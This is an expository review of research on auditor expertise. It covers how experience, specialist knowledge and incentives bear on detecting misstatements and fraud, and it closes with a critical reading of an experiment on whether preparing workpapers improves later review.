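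To explain variation, in the statistical sense, is to reduce the error in predicting who will do well. Suppose auditors' scores on a task have a variance of 100. If predictions based on years of service leave errors with a variance of 90, years of service explain 10 per cent of the variation. If predictions based on knowledge and ability leave errors with a variance of 70, those measures explain 30 per cent. (These figures are only an illustration.)

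The more experienced auditors did better on average, but Bonner and Lewis found that knowledge and ability explained individual differences in performance better than experience did. Both findings can be true because auditors with the same length of service vary so much.

Comparing years of service with knowledge and ability is somewhat biased towards knowledge and ability. Several measures together will nearly always explain more of the variation in performance than a single measure, unless the researcher corrects for the number of measures. A test of what a task requires is also more closely related to the task than years of service are.

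Knowledge and experience are not really competing explanations of performance. If years of service help only by increasing what an auditor knows, as in Libby and Luft's model, they would add nothing to a prediction of performance once knowledge was measured perfectly. A firm without such a measure can still learn something from an auditor's length of service, but it will learn more by asking which tasks she has done and what training she had for them.

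In his published discussion of the study, Garry Marchant proposed treating performance as an output and asking which inputs produce it and how those inputs are related. The relationship matters for training because the most able auditors will gain most from a course if ability multiplies the benefit of knowledge, but may gain least if ability can substitute for knowledge. In the second case, they could already have worked out much of what the course teaches.

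Rank also depends on what firms reward. Bol, Estep and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Tacit Knowledge in Auditor Expertise and Human Capital Development*, set out to update a 1997 model by Tan and Libby. In that model, firms value tacit knowledge (practical know-how picked up without formal teaching) in experienced auditors but not in inexperienced ones. If firms promote people partly for knowing how to handle colleagues, for example, comparing managers with staff will partly measure a skill that may do little to uncover a misstatement.

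### Judgments with no known right answer

Bonner and Lewis found that experienced auditors did better "given our performance criteria". The qualification matters because many audit judgments have no answer a researcher can look up. Davis and Solomon gave three examples: how large an error must be to count as material, how likely an account is to contain errors before anyone considers the controls, and how reliable those controls are.

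Researchers have usually dealt with this by asking a panel of experienced auditors for the answer, or by measuring how much auditors agree. According to *A review of expertise in auditing* (Mohd Iskandar, 2003), the main measures in the early studies included agreement between auditors, how they weighted evidence, and how well they understood their own judgments.

If the true risk on a nine-point scale is 7 but the panel and every manager in the study answer 4, a junior who answers 7 will get the lowest score.

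Agreement has a similar weakness. Bonner defended it partly by citing Ashton (1985), which found it closely related to accuracy in two accounting studies where the right answer was known. She also noted that firms design training and decision aids to increase agreement, and that auditors often cite it when defending themselves in court. Both points explain why agreement matters to firms, but training that makes auditors agree can also give them all the same mistake.

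A simple model shows how auditors' agreement with each other can diverge from their accuracy. In the model, each auditor's judgment is the sum of the truth, a bias that all auditors share, and a personal error, each varying independently from case to case. The truth and the personal errors each have a variance of 1.

| Variance of the shared bias | Correlation between two auditors | Correlation between an auditor and the truth |
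|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the second row, auditors agree more but are less accurate. When auditors share no bias, they can agree more only if their individual errors shrink, so agreement is a good guide to accuracy. The high agreement among the managers Bonner studied is therefore a good sign only if their firms had taught them something true about analytical procedures.

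In *Tax Audit Quality*, Siglé, Muehlbacher and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by planting risks in a business case and giving it to 353 auditors from the tax authorities of Austria, Ireland, Lithuania and the Netherlands. They wrote two versions, one with only traditional risks and one that added risks from the company's computer systems. Experts at the tax authorities checked that the cases were realistic.

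Auditors with more experience were no better at detecting the traditional risks. The auditors who best detected the computer-related risks had both experience and technology readiness, a willingness to take up new technology. The first result resembles that of the payroll study, and Bonner's explanation could apply if every tax auditor learns the traditional risks early. But Siglé and colleagues had expected experience to help, so this explanation also comes after the fact. They also warn that experience can narrow an auditor's attention to familiar signs, which may cancel some of its benefit.

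The researchers measured how well participants planned audits of hypothetical cases, not whether they then found a wrong figure. Tax auditors also do a somewhat different job from financial statement auditors, because they don't choose their clients or depend on them for fees. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that experience by itself makes auditors better at spotting risks.

### What industry specialists know

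Mohd Iskandar describes how research later turned to knowledge of particular industries. Many auditors work mostly on one kind of client, such as banks or hospitals, so researchers can compare auditors who have the same years of service but different knowledge.

Skills should carry over between industries to the extent that the work is the same. Davis and Solomon cite an experiment by Singley and Anderson (1985) in which practice with one word processor reduced the work of learning another by 60 to 90 per cent, depending on how similar the programs were. An auditor who moves from manufacturers to banks can still use what she knows about documents and cutoff, but much of what she knows about obsolete stock will be useless.

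Solomon, Shields and Whittington (1999) studied what industry specialists know that other auditors don't, which includes harmless explanations for unusual figures in their industry. This knowledge keeps specialists from investigating price changes and seasonal swings as if they were misstatements, but it could also make it easier for them to explain away a real misstatement.

Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) planted errors in audit work and gave it to specialists from inside and outside the industry. The specialists were better at finding errors in their own industry. This design controls for general ability much as Bonner's pair of tasks does. If specialists were simply the best auditors in their firms, they should have done about as well in an unfamiliar industry. The auditors held different ranks and were checking other people's work, so the study also bears on how well reviewers catch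 mistakes.

Hammersley (2006) examined how specialists recognise a misstatement when they have only some of the signs. In an invented example, a bank hides bad loans by renewing them just before payments fall due. The signs might be a burst of renewals, very few overdue loans, and widespread job losses among local borrowers. An auditor who specialises in banks might see only the first two and ask about the borrowers, while one who specialises in retailers might conclude from the same two that the bank had managed its loans well.

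In Hammersley's study, industry specialists working on a case in their own industry could use a partial pattern of signs to work out what might be wrong, and they raised their assessment of the risk. Specialists from another industry were much less able to do so. Partial patterns are probably normal on an audit, because different people test different accounts and nobody has assembled the signs in advance.

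These experiments are the clearest evidence that specific knowledge helps auditors find misstatements, because the researchers knew which misstatements they had planted. But auditors choose their specialties, or firms choose for them, and someone who enjoys working on banks may have learned a lot about banking elsewhere. So the experiments can't show how much a randomly chosen auditor would improve after five years in one industry.

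### Evidence from published accounts

Field studies use real audits, in which auditors have full access to documents, work in teams and face consequences for mistakes. *Auditor Attributes and Audit Effectiveness Through the Lens of Accounting Errors* (2026) follows 266 large Australian listed companies over 11 years. Accounting errors were less likely when either the audit firm or the individual partner specialised in the company's industry. They were also less likely the longer the firm and the partner had served the company, and more likely after a change of partner.

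The finding about partners is especially useful because a specialist firm's performance may also reflect better manuals, software and colleagues to consult. The effect of long service is consistent with auditors learning more about a particular client over time. On this evidence, moving an experienced partner to an unfamiliar company may leave her unable to use some of what she knows.

But companies and partners do not come together at random. Well-run companies may prefer specialists, and specialists with a choice of clients may avoid companies whose books are a mess. Suppose that 5 per cent of well-run companies and 15 per cent of badly run ones publish accounts with errors, whoever audits them:

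| Auditor | Well-run clients | Badly run clients | Expected number with errors | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 80 | 40 | 10 | 8.3% |
| Other | 20 | 60 | 10 | 12.5% |

In this invented example, the specialists' clients have a third fewer errors per client, even though specialist knowledge has no effect. Researchers try to remove such differences by comparing companies that are alike in size, governance and other respects. The Australian study adjusts for other causes of misstatements, and it found fewer errors at companies with strong governance and effective audit committees. Such adjustments work only for qualities that someone has measured. A partner may turn down a client after one bad meeting with its finance director, and no database records what the partner learned there.

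The findings about tenure have similar problems. A company in trouble may be more likely to change its auditor, and a partner who senses trouble may be glad to leave. Published errors also include only those that somebody found. A partner who has missed the same error for eight years will have a clean record until a successor finds it. Depending on how researchers date the error, the change of partner can then appear to have caused it.

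Beyer, Draeger and Rapley (2020), in *Audit Engagement Review*, looked for a measure of auditors' work that depends less on the client. Misstated accounts reflect both management's incentives and the auditor's work, but only the auditor writes the audit report. They searched 1,875 audit reports on US-listed companies for mistakes such as wrong dates, misspellings and missing wording that the rules require. Reports with mistakes were more common when auditors finished close to the filing deadline. Companies whose reports had mistakes were also more likely to make small corrections to their accounts later, but no more likely to make serious ones.

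Beyer and colleagues then calculated each partner's rate of report mistakes and looked at other companies the partner audited. Partners with higher rates had more later corrections at those companies too. This makes it less likely that one difficult client explains the whole pattern and suggests that something about the partner carries over from audit to audit. It could be carelessness or an overfull schedule as easily as a lack of knowledge. Partners known to be careless may also end up with clients other partners don't want.

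## Detecting fraud, which is rare and concealed

Fraud is harder to detect than error because the people responsible for the accounts are trying to make them look normal. When a bookkeeper records January's sales in December by mistake, the shipping papers will usually be dated January, but if the finance director recorded them early to reach a profit target, the papers may be dated December. Fraud is also rarer than error, so auditors have few chances to learn what it looks like.

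*Auditors' Experience with Material Irregularities* (Loebbecke, Eining and Willingham, 1989) surveyed audit partners about how often they had encountered material irregularities, as the profession then called fraud. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification of Fraud Risks* (Simon, 2008) cites that paper as evidence that auditors lack extensive experience with false financial statements. *Enhancing the Auditor's Fraud Detection Ability* (Kapardis, 1999) surveyed 108 auditors and found that even experienced ones rarely encounter material irregularities.

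Suppose that 1 company in 100 commits fraud and that an auditor works on five audits a year. She will have a fraudulent client once every 20 years on average, and there is a 60 per cent chance that she will have none in her first ten years. She may also miss the fraud, and she will then remember those accounts as an example of honest ones.

Most people who commit fraud at work also try to hide it. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated. The perpetrators created false paper documents in 39 per cent of cases and altered genuine ones in 33 per cent. Only 11 per cent of cases involved no attempt at concealment.

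A dishonest manager can also react to the audit. The University of Alabama describes research that distinguishes levels of strategic reasoning among auditors. At the lowest level, auditors follow standard procedures. At the next, they adjust their tests after considering how managers might manipulate the accounts. Above that, they anticipate how managers will respond to those tests. For example, if an auditor always writes to the ten customers who owe the most, a manager can spread invented sales over a hundred small accounts. An auditor who expected this would also write to some customers who owe less.

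### What partners and bankers made of false accounts

In *Detecting Deception* (2001), Paul Johnson, Stefano Grazioli, Karim Jamal and Glen Berryman asked 24 partners from international audit firms to review four cases about real companies. The partners did not know that all four companies had committed fraud. Many missed the manipulations, but a small number consistently found them.

Experience of fraud at work is unlikely to explain their success, since any one auditor detects so few cases. Johnson and colleagues suggested that these partners used rules of thumb they had learned from being deceived in everyday life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described how we predict what people will do by asking what they want. Similarly, an auditor who notices something inconsistent in the accounts can ask whether it would help management reach a goal, and whether management could have caused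 it.

In Simon's example, a company sharply raises the credit limits of several customers but does not increase its allowance for bad debts. This could be an oversight. But if management wants to continue a run of rising earnings, both decisions help, because easier credit increases sales now and the low allowance hides the losses from customers who don't pay.

Johnson and colleagues attributed failures to faults in the accounting knowledge that auditors need to apply these rules of thumb. Someone may be good at spotting a dishonest car dealer and still not see how a finance director could use a bad-debt allowance to raise profit. On this theory, auditors who want to detect fraud must know at least enough about how accounts are produced to work out which entries would serve a particular goal.

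The researchers wrote a computer program that followed these rules, and it detected the fraud in all four cases. They then gave the program faults based on each partner's errors. The altered versions accounted for 84 of the 96 results (24 partners with four cases each).

That is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers chose the faults after seeing the errors. Many of the results were also failures to detect fraud, so a program that never flagged fraud would have matched many of them. None of the companies was honest, so a partner who suspected every company would have done as well as one who could tell fraudulent companies from honest ones.

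*Errors in Detecting Financial Deception* (Grazioli, 1998) examines more closely where people's reasoning goes wrong. Grazioli studied 18 loan officers at a large American bank, with an average of 15 years in finance. Each read one realistic application for a $5 million loan and rated the risk while thinking aloud. The companies had made themselves look more profitable than they were, for instance by overvaluing inventory or inventing assets.

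Only four of the 18 recognised that the application was misleading. Six thought the company was a sound borrower, and eight thought it was having genuine business trouble. Grazioli compared each officer's reasoning with that of a program like the one in the partner study and counted the errors at each step:

| Step | Error | Opportunities | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Missed a false figure or saw nothing odd in it | 48 | 24 |
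| Explaining | Accepted the figure as true | 24 | 10 |
| Explaining | Took it as a sign of real business trouble | the same 24 | 5 |
| Checking | Failed to confirm a correct suspicion | 24 | 0 |
| Concluding | Ignored an earlier suspicion or explanation in the final rating | 24 | 8 |

The officers' most common error was not noticing a false figure, but officers who detected the deception missed about as many false figures as those who did not. The two groups differed in how they explained the figures they had noticed. Those who detected the deception made an error at this step in 18 per cent of their opportunities, and the others in 91 per cent.

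Part of that difference is true by definition, since nobody can conclude that an application is misleading without considering deception. With only four successful officers, the study could also easily have missed a real difference in noticing. Still, the officers accepted or found an innocent explanation for 15 of the 24 false figures that struck them as odd. Training people only to spot unusual figures would not have helped with those.

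### Asking what management wants

Auditors do not seem to use this strategy reliably without a prompt. According to Simon, a 1992 study by Johnson and colleagues found that most partners carrying out a second partner's review of an audit did not use management's goals consistently and successfully to detect fraud. Johnson, Grazioli and Jamal followed up in *Fraud detection* (1993) by prompting two partners who had missed the fraud at first, but two people are too few to establish whether prompting works.

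Simon ran a test with less experienced auditors who were planning an audit, and distinguished red flags from fraud risks. A red flag is a general warning sign, such as a bonus that depends on the share price. A fraud risk is a specific way in which management may be falsifying the accounts. Auditors can see a red flag and rate the danger of fraud as high without knowing where to look for it.

He prompted some auditors to link the red flags and unusual ratios in a case to management's goals. These auditors identified more risks relevant to the actual fraud, without listing more risks overall. Those who identified more relevant risks chose more tests aimed at the fraud, and those who identified more irrelevant risks chose more irrelevant tests. Requiring auditors to write down the figures they expected did not add to the benefit of the prompt.

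Simon's case contained a fraud, so his experiment could not show how often the prompt would lead auditors to suspect honest managers, who also want higher earnings.

An auditor who knows management's goal also has to consider how management could hide what it did. Grazioli, Johnson and Jamal (2006), in *A Cognitive Approach to Fraud Detection*, described a small set of deception tactics. Five of them are listed here with invented examples from the garden-tool wholesaler:

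| Tactic | What the deceiver does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hides something | Leaves suppliers' invoices out of the records |
| Dazzling | Buries something in confusing detail | Splits one doubtful debt among dozens of accounts |
| Decoying | Draws attention elsewhere | Starts a long argument over a minor lease |
| Repackaging | Presents one thing as another | Records repairs as new equipment |
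| Mimicking | Invents something that looks real | Forges orders and shipping papers for false sales |

These categories might help an auditor decide what to test. If she suspects masking, she should start outside the ledger, as she would when looking for omitted purchases. If she suspects mimicking, she should start with the recorded sale and look for evidence that management could not have produced. Cranford and colleagues (2021) use several of the same categories in research on computer security, so the tactics are not unique to accounting.

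### Why most suspicions turn out to be wrong

Even a skilled auditor will mostly suspect honest companies, because there are so many more of them. The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose that 1 company in 100 commits fraud, and that an auditor flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent companies and 10 per cent of the honest ones. Among 10,000 companies, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
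|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

The probability that a flagged company is fraudulent is

P(fraud | flagged) = 80 / (80 + 990) ≈ 7%

The auditor judges most honest companies and most fraudulent ones correctly, yet 93 per cent of the companies she flags are honest. For half of her suspicions to be right, she would have to flag fewer than 1 per cent of honest companies while still catching 80 per cent of fraudulent ones. *Advancing the assessment of automated deception detection systems* likewise argues that, where deceit is rare, researchers who ignore the base rate overestimate how accurate and useful their automated systems are.

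The auditor then needs to look for more evidence. If the auditor applies a second, independent check with the same accuracy to the flagged companies, 64 fraudulent and 99 honest ones will fail it. The probability of fraud rises to 39 per cent among companies that fail both checks, and to 84 per cent among those that also fail a third such check.

When there is fraud, an auditor's checks may not be independent of each other. A manager who has forged an invoice will probably forge the matching shipping document too, and can tell the sales staff what to say. A company that conceals fraud carefully may then pass the same checks as an honest one. This is one reason auditors give more weight to evidence from outside the company, such as from a real customer or a bank.

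The base rate also affects what auditors learn. At five audits a year, the auditor in this example would flag about 13 clients in 25 years and be right about one of them. Each of the other 12 flags would take up her time and annoy a client without uncovering fraud. She could easily conclude that unusual figures have innocent explanations, which is nearly always true, and then accept such an explanation in the one case that is fraud.

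### Does experience or a fraud assessment help?

Knapp and Knapp (2001), in *The effects of experience and explicit fraud risk assessment in detecting fraud with analytical procedures*, compared audit managers with less experienced seniors. They explicitly instructed only some of the auditors to assess the risk of fraud. Managers assessed the risk more effectively than seniors, and the instructions helped. Years of looking at ordinary accounts may have helped managers recognise abnormal ones. Selective promotion may also explain part of the difference, as in Tubbs's comparison of ranks.

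Later experiments gave less encouraging results. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* reports an experiment on how risk assessments made during planning affect auditors during fieldwork. Auditors led to expect a low risk of fraud were less sceptical than auditors given no information about the risk. Staff auditors were more sceptical than seniors. If most clients are honest, most assessments will be low, and these low assessments may make auditors less alert at the few clients where the assessment is wrong.

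A high assessment may not help much either. Simon reports that in several experiments, including Asare and Wright (2004), auditors who thought the risk of fraud was higher did more work but did not choose different or more effective tests. For example, an auditor might send 60 letters to customers instead of the usual 40. If the manager supplied false addresses and is answering the letters, the extra 20 will only produce more false reassurance.

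More specific advice can have a large effect. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) gave experienced auditors extracts from calls in which chief executives discussed their companies' earnings. Some of the companies had committed fraud. The researchers told some of the auditors that cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their words conflict with their beliefs, can show in speech and help reveal deception. According to the University of Illinois, auditors given this instruction were 70 per cent accurate in spotting fraud, compared with 43 per cent for those without it.

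The auditors who received the instruction also described the warning signs at fraudulent companies more fully, so they seem to have paid closer attention to the evidence, not just become more suspicious of everyone. But fraudulent companies were much more common in the experiment than among audit clients, so on real audits an accuracy of 70 per cent would still produce many more false alarms than detected frauds.

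Research on students offers limited evidence about which experiences help people detect fraud. Strand and Lancaster (2001), in *An experimental assessment of business students' performance*, studied which students recognised an increased risk of employee theft. Students did better if they had encountered such theft at work, had learned more accounting or had read more about the subject. Part-time work alone did not help, and neither did fraud training from an employer. The study did not control who had encountered theft, and employee theft is very different from falsifying a balance sheet. But the results agree with Kapardis's conclusion that neither audit experience nor red flags alone are enough to improve auditors' detection of fraud.

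### Who uncovers fraud

People often cite the ACFE's figures as evidence that auditors almost never find fraud. In its 2026 report, tips uncovered 43 per cent of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit, which a company's own staff usually carry out, uncovered 15 per cent, management's reviews 13 per cent and external audits 2 per cent.

These figures mostly concern theft. The two kinds of fraud differ a great deal, although one case can involve both:

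| | Theft or misuse of assets | False financial statements |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 90% | 6% |
| Median loss | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Median duration before detection | 9 to 18 months, depending on the scheme | 24 months |

Much employee theft is too small to be material, so an external auditor may do her job well and never come across it. False financial statements made up 6 per cent of the ACFE's 2,402 cases, or about 144, and external auditors uncovered 2 per cent of all cases, or about 48. The ACFE does not report separately who uncovered the false statements, so external auditors could have uncovered anywhere from none to a third of them. The data also cover only cases that fraud examiners investigated, and there is no way to tell how closely these resemble fraud in general.

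Some evidence covers false statements alone, but it is old and comes from small samples. Brennan and McGrath (2007), in *Financial Statement Fraud*, studied 14 American and European companies that had been through official investigations. Senior managers committed most of the frauds, usually by recording false sales. Managers, either existing or new, also discovered most of them. New managers have a reason to look, because losses they expose in their first months are their predecessors' fault.

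*Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (1999), sponsored by COSO, a committee of American accounting bodies, covered cases that the SEC had investigated between 1987 and 1997. The chief executive appeared to be involved in 72 per cent of them. That makes it risky to apply the ACFE's figures to false financial statements. Internal auditors and managers can catch a clerk who steals, but they are much less able to catch their own boss falsifying the accounts.

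External auditors do catch some fraud. *Effective methods for detecting fraudulent financial reporting* describes interviews in which 24 experienced auditors from the four largest firms named 58 methods that had worked for them. These included particular analytical procedures, letters to outsiders, knowledge of the client's business and following up tips from suppliers. Because the researchers asked about successes, the interviews do not show how often these methods fail.

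### Ignorance or reluctance

Auditors may also miss fraud because they have little incentive to look for it. The client pays the fee and can hire another firm next year. Accusing the client's finance director of lying could end the relationship, and the accusation will usually be wrong.

Because fraud is rare, the incentive to investigate is even weaker. Suppose that a full investigation costs $50,000 and always establishes whether there is fraud. If 7 per cent of flagged companies are fraudulent, as in the earlier illustration, the firm will spend roughly $700,000 for each fraud it finds. A missed fraud can lead to a very expensive lawsuit, but it may also stay hidden until the partner has retired. A firm that considered only its own costs might reasonably decide not to investigate every suspicion.

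Incentives do not fully explain why auditors miss fraud, because many also miss it when they have no client to lose. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, many partners missed the frauds even though they were reviewing written cases and no fee depended on their answers. The loan officers had even less reason to ignore deception, since their bank would lose money if the borrower was lying, but 14 of the 18 missed it. They may have had some reason to approve loans, if their bank rewarded lending. Simon's prompt and the instruction about speech also improved auditors' judgments without changing their pay or their relationships with clients.

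Reluctance matters more once an auditor knows the accounts are wrong. Messier and Schmidt (2018) gave auditors two known misstatements that partly offset each other and varied whether the client pressured them. Auditors were most likely to insist on correcting both in full when there was no pressure and the misstatements were in different accounts. Ignorance can't explain the effect of the pressure, because all the auditors had been told about the misstatements.

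Holding auditors accountable for their work may counter some of this. DeZoort and Harrison's study of 878 auditors, *Understanding Auditors' Sense of Responsibility for Detecting Fraud Within Organizations* (2018), found that accountability made them feel more responsible for detecting fraud. That may not lead them to find more of it, since an auditor who feels responsible may respond only by sending more letters.

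Incentives and ignorance are also hard to separate because incentives can produce ignorance. Hobson and colleagues expected their instruction to work by weakening a learned tendency to overlook signs of fraud. If auditors learn that tendency over years in which raising a suspicion brings trouble and rarely proves justified, they will still have it in an experiment where no client is watching. The partners' failures on paper cases therefore don't completely rule out incentives as a cause. A better test would follow new auditors at firms that reward well-founded suspicions, even when they prove wrong, and compare them after several years with auditors at firms that don't.

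## Whether preparing audit work makes a better reviewer of it

If a staff auditor misses a misstatement, through ignorance or reluctance, more senior auditors can still catch it when they review her workpapers. Audit managers spend more than half their time on such reviews, according to Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*.

Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development*, quotes the PCAOB's requirement that a reviewer check whether the preparer did the work and documented it, whether the test achieved its objective, and whether the results support the conclusion. The reviewer may discuss the workpaper with the preparer or only read it.

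Workpaper review allows a direct comparison of judging work with producing it, because auditors both prepare and review workpapers, and researchers can plant mistakes in the workpapers to score the reviews.

Researchers divide these mistakes into mechanical and conceptual errors. Mechanical errors are slips in carrying out or documenting a test, such as a missing signature. Conceptual errors are mistakes in reasoning, classification or the choice of test, such as taking a sample of invoices from the wrong month. We might expect preparing audit work to help reviewers more with mechanical errors, since someone who has filled in the form knows where slips happen. A reviewer must know what a test is for to notice that it cannot work, and auditors who copy last year's file may never learn that.

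### Which ranks find which errors

Ramsay (1994) found that seniors detected more of the mechanical errors in workpapers, while managers detected more of the conceptual ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one rank lower, with staff auditors more accurate than seniors on mechanical errors and less accurate on conceptual ones.

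The results for mechanical errors do not fit well with the view that preparing work makes people good at reviewing it. Managers have probably prepared many more workpapers over their careers than staff auditors have, so if that experience were enough, managers should find the most mechanical errors. Perhaps the skill fades without recent practice, or perhaps managers still have it but pay attention to other things. Comparing ranks cannot show which explanation is right, because with each promotion auditors prepare less, review more and learn to look for different problems.

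There is some evidence that seniors and managers review differently. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found that the two ranks differed in how extensively they reviewed and in how they split their time between forming an opinion and dealing with documentation.

But attention probably isn't the whole explanation. Professional guidance advised seniors to concentrate on mechanical errors and managers on conceptual ones, although surveys suggested that both usually looked for everything. In *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, Bamber and Ramsay (1997) had 35 managers and 39 seniors review a realistic set of workpapers. Half specialised as the guidance recommended, and half looked for every kind of error. Those who specialised were significantly less accurate and, as Bamber and Ramsay later reported, took longer on average. If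 seniors and managers differed only in what they looked for, telling them what to look for should not have made them less accurate.

Specialising may do harm because a reviewer can't tell what type of mistake it is until she has found it and thought about it. A missing cross-reference is a mechanical error, but it may also be the only sign that nobody did the test.

Another possible explanation is that auditors at different ranks organise their knowledge of workpaper errors differently. Researchers had assumed this for years before Harding (2010) tested it on managers, seniors and staff in *Understanding the structure of audit workpaper error knowledge*. Knowledge structures did differ by rank, and the differences were associated with how well auditors found conceptual errors, but not with how well they found mechanical ones.

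How auditors organise their knowledge may help explain why managers are better at finding conceptual errors, although managers also know more accounting and have seen more clients. It does not seem to explain why staff are better at finding mechanical errors. Recent practice at preparing workpapers remains a plausible explanation.

### What a second reviewer adds

Harding and Trotman also combined the results of individual reviewers into groups. Groups made up of a staff auditor and a senior found more than groups of two seniors or two staff auditors. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a staff auditor finds 50 per cent of mechanical errors and 30 per cent of conceptual ones, that a senior does the reverse, and that the workpapers contain equal numbers of each. If the reviewers' misses are independent, they will find these shares:

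| Reviewers | Mechanical errors found | Conceptual errors found | All errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One staff auditor | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| One senior | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Two staff auditors | 75% | 51% | 63% |
| Two seniors | 51% | 75% | 63% |
| One of each | 65% | 65% | 65% |

A second reviewer of the same rank adds 23 percentage points here, and one of a different rank adds only 2 more. Bamber and Ramsay found that seniors' and managers' reviews combined were more effective than those of either rank alone, but most of that benefit could come from having two reviewers. Harding and Trotman's comparison is more informative because it also includes pairs of the same rank. Mixing ranks would help more if auditors of the same rank tended to miss the same errors, which seems likely when they have had the same training.

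*Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that reviewers were overconfident in their judgments about workpaper errors, and that staff and seniors did not differ in this. Such overconfidence gives reviewers little reason to ask for a second opinion.

Reviewers can fail to notice preparers doing something they do themselves. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* reports strong evidence that reviewers tailored their own work to the preferences of whoever would review it next. They were less aware that preparers were doing the same for them.

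### An experiment on preparing before reviewing

In all these studies, auditors had reached their rank through some mixture of ability, training and practice, so a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of preparing work has to decide who prepares it. Carrasco did this for her doctoral dissertation at the University of Alabama. She was concerned that firms were sending basic tests to distant service centres, which would leave new auditors to review work they had never done. She drew on a theory of learning that says people must be able to apply a procedure before they can evaluate someone else's use of it.

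Her participants were 76 master's students in accounting with zero to 24 weeks of audit experience, averaging about seven. She chose tests of investments because few such students had done any. She randomly assigned the participants to prepare or review a first set of workpapers, and to work alone or in a room with someone playing an audit manager. The students knew that this person was playing a part and would not review their work.

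In the first task, the preparers tested the investments of a fictional company, Halcyon Boards, and recorded their work and conclusions. The reviewers received the same tests, already completed without errors, and wrote comments and their own conclusion. The task took 23 minutes on average. All the students then answered three questions and learned the correct answers.

In the second task, every student reviewed workpapers on the investments of another fictional company, Kinetic Canoes. Carrasco had planted eight errors in the workpapers, following the approach in Owhoso and colleagues' study of industry specialists. Some involved commercial paper, which is short-term company debt, or the accounting category of an investment, which affects how the company reports changes in the investment's value.

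| Planted error | Type |
|---|---|
| No reference to where the preparer had checked sale prices against invoices or a broker's statement | Mechanical |
| No signature from the preparer on a workpaper | Mechanical |
| An adjustment for interest that left out the interest on commercial paper | Mechanical |
| An adjustment with its debit and credit reversed | Mechanical |
| A portfolio containing investments other than S&P 500 shares and AA-rated debt | Mechanical |
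| Bonds in the wrong category | Conceptual |
| Commercial paper in the wrong category | Conceptual |
| Commercial paper signed off as tested for its year-end value, when the preparer had tested only the purchase price | Conceptual |

Carrasco counted an error as found if a student made any comment that raised it, including a request for more work or for advice. Students lost no marks for objecting to something that was correct. She analysed the results of 67 students, who found these average numbers of errors:

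| First task | Students | Mechanical (out of 5) | Conceptual (out of 3) | Total (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, alone | 18 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Reviewed, manager present | 16 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| Prepared, alone | 19 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Prepared, manager present | 14 | 1.14 | 0.50 | 1.57 |

Three of the four groups performed about the same. Among students who had the manager in the room, those who had prepared work first found more mechanical errors than those who had reviewed it. When students worked alone, those who had prepared found slightly fewer errors, though chance could easily explain the difference. Those who had prepared did no better at finding conceptual errors in either setting.

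All the groups did badly, and none would have offered much protection if the workpapers had been real. The 67 students found 67 errors in total, an average of one out of eight each, and even the best group missed about four in every five.

### How strong the evidence is

The result depends on few observations. The 14 students who prepared with the manager present found 16 mechanical errors in total. At the rate of the students who reviewed with the manager present, they would have found about five, so the benefit of preparing is about 11 extra errors.

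Carrasco's main statistical test also gives this group a great deal of influence. She predicted that the students who prepared with the manager present would do best, followed by those who prepared alone, those who reviewed with the manager present, and those who reviewed alone. She tested this order by giving the groups weights of 4, 1, −2 and −3. For mechanical errors, the weighted sum is

(4 × 1.14) + (1 × 0.26) − (2 × 0.38) − (3 × 0.33) = 3.07

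A sum well above zero supports the prediction. But if the best group had found an average of only 0.33 mechanical errors, like the students who reviewed alone, the sum would have been −0.17. Carrasco expected the students who prepared alone to come second, but they came last.

A more direct test compares the benefit of preparing with and without the manager present. For mechanical errors, chance would produce a difference this large in the predicted direction about 1 per cent of the time. For all eight errors together, the figure is about 9 per cent, which is weak evidence.

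Some of the statistics Carrasco reports are inconsistent. For the overall effect of preparing on total errors, she gives an F statistic (which compares the difference between groups with the variation within them) of 0.06 and a p value of 0.227. The means and standard deviations in the same table imply an F of about 0.57, which fits the p value, so the 0.06 is probably a misprint. For the weighted test on mechanical errors, she reports an F of 8.88 and a p value of 0.021, but an F that large would normally have a p value of about 0.004. The averages for the best group don't quite add up either, since 1.14 and 0.50 make 1.64, not 1.57. These errors do not overturn the finding, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

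The abstract reports more broadly that staff auditors who prepare basic tests before reviewing find more mechanical errors than those who only review. The overall averages, 0.64 and 0.35, support this, but the sentence leaves out that preparing did not help participants who worked alone. The abstract also calls the participants staff auditors, although they were students.

### What the students may have learned

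Carrasco explains the result with a theory from social psychology. People tend to associate a superior's presence with being judged, so they try harder, and the extra effort helps most on tasks they know. Students who had prepared the tests would know the procedures better and so gain more from the manager's presence.

Students with the manager in the room spent longer on the second task, about 18 minutes compared with 15. The pattern in mechanical errors remained when Carrasco adjusted for this. It also remained when she adjusted for the students' audit experience and prior knowledge of investments, both of which happened to be slightly higher among those who prepared.

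However, the second task was a review, and the students who had reviewed first had just done one, so they were probably familiar with the work too. The familiarity theory fits the results only if preparing had made students familiar with the tests in a way that 20 minutes of reading somebody else's tests did not. That is possible, but Carrasco found little sign of it in a knowledge test that the students took before and after the two tasks. Their total scores did not reliably change. On questions about procedures, the four groups' scores changed somewhat differently, but the evidence for this was modest.

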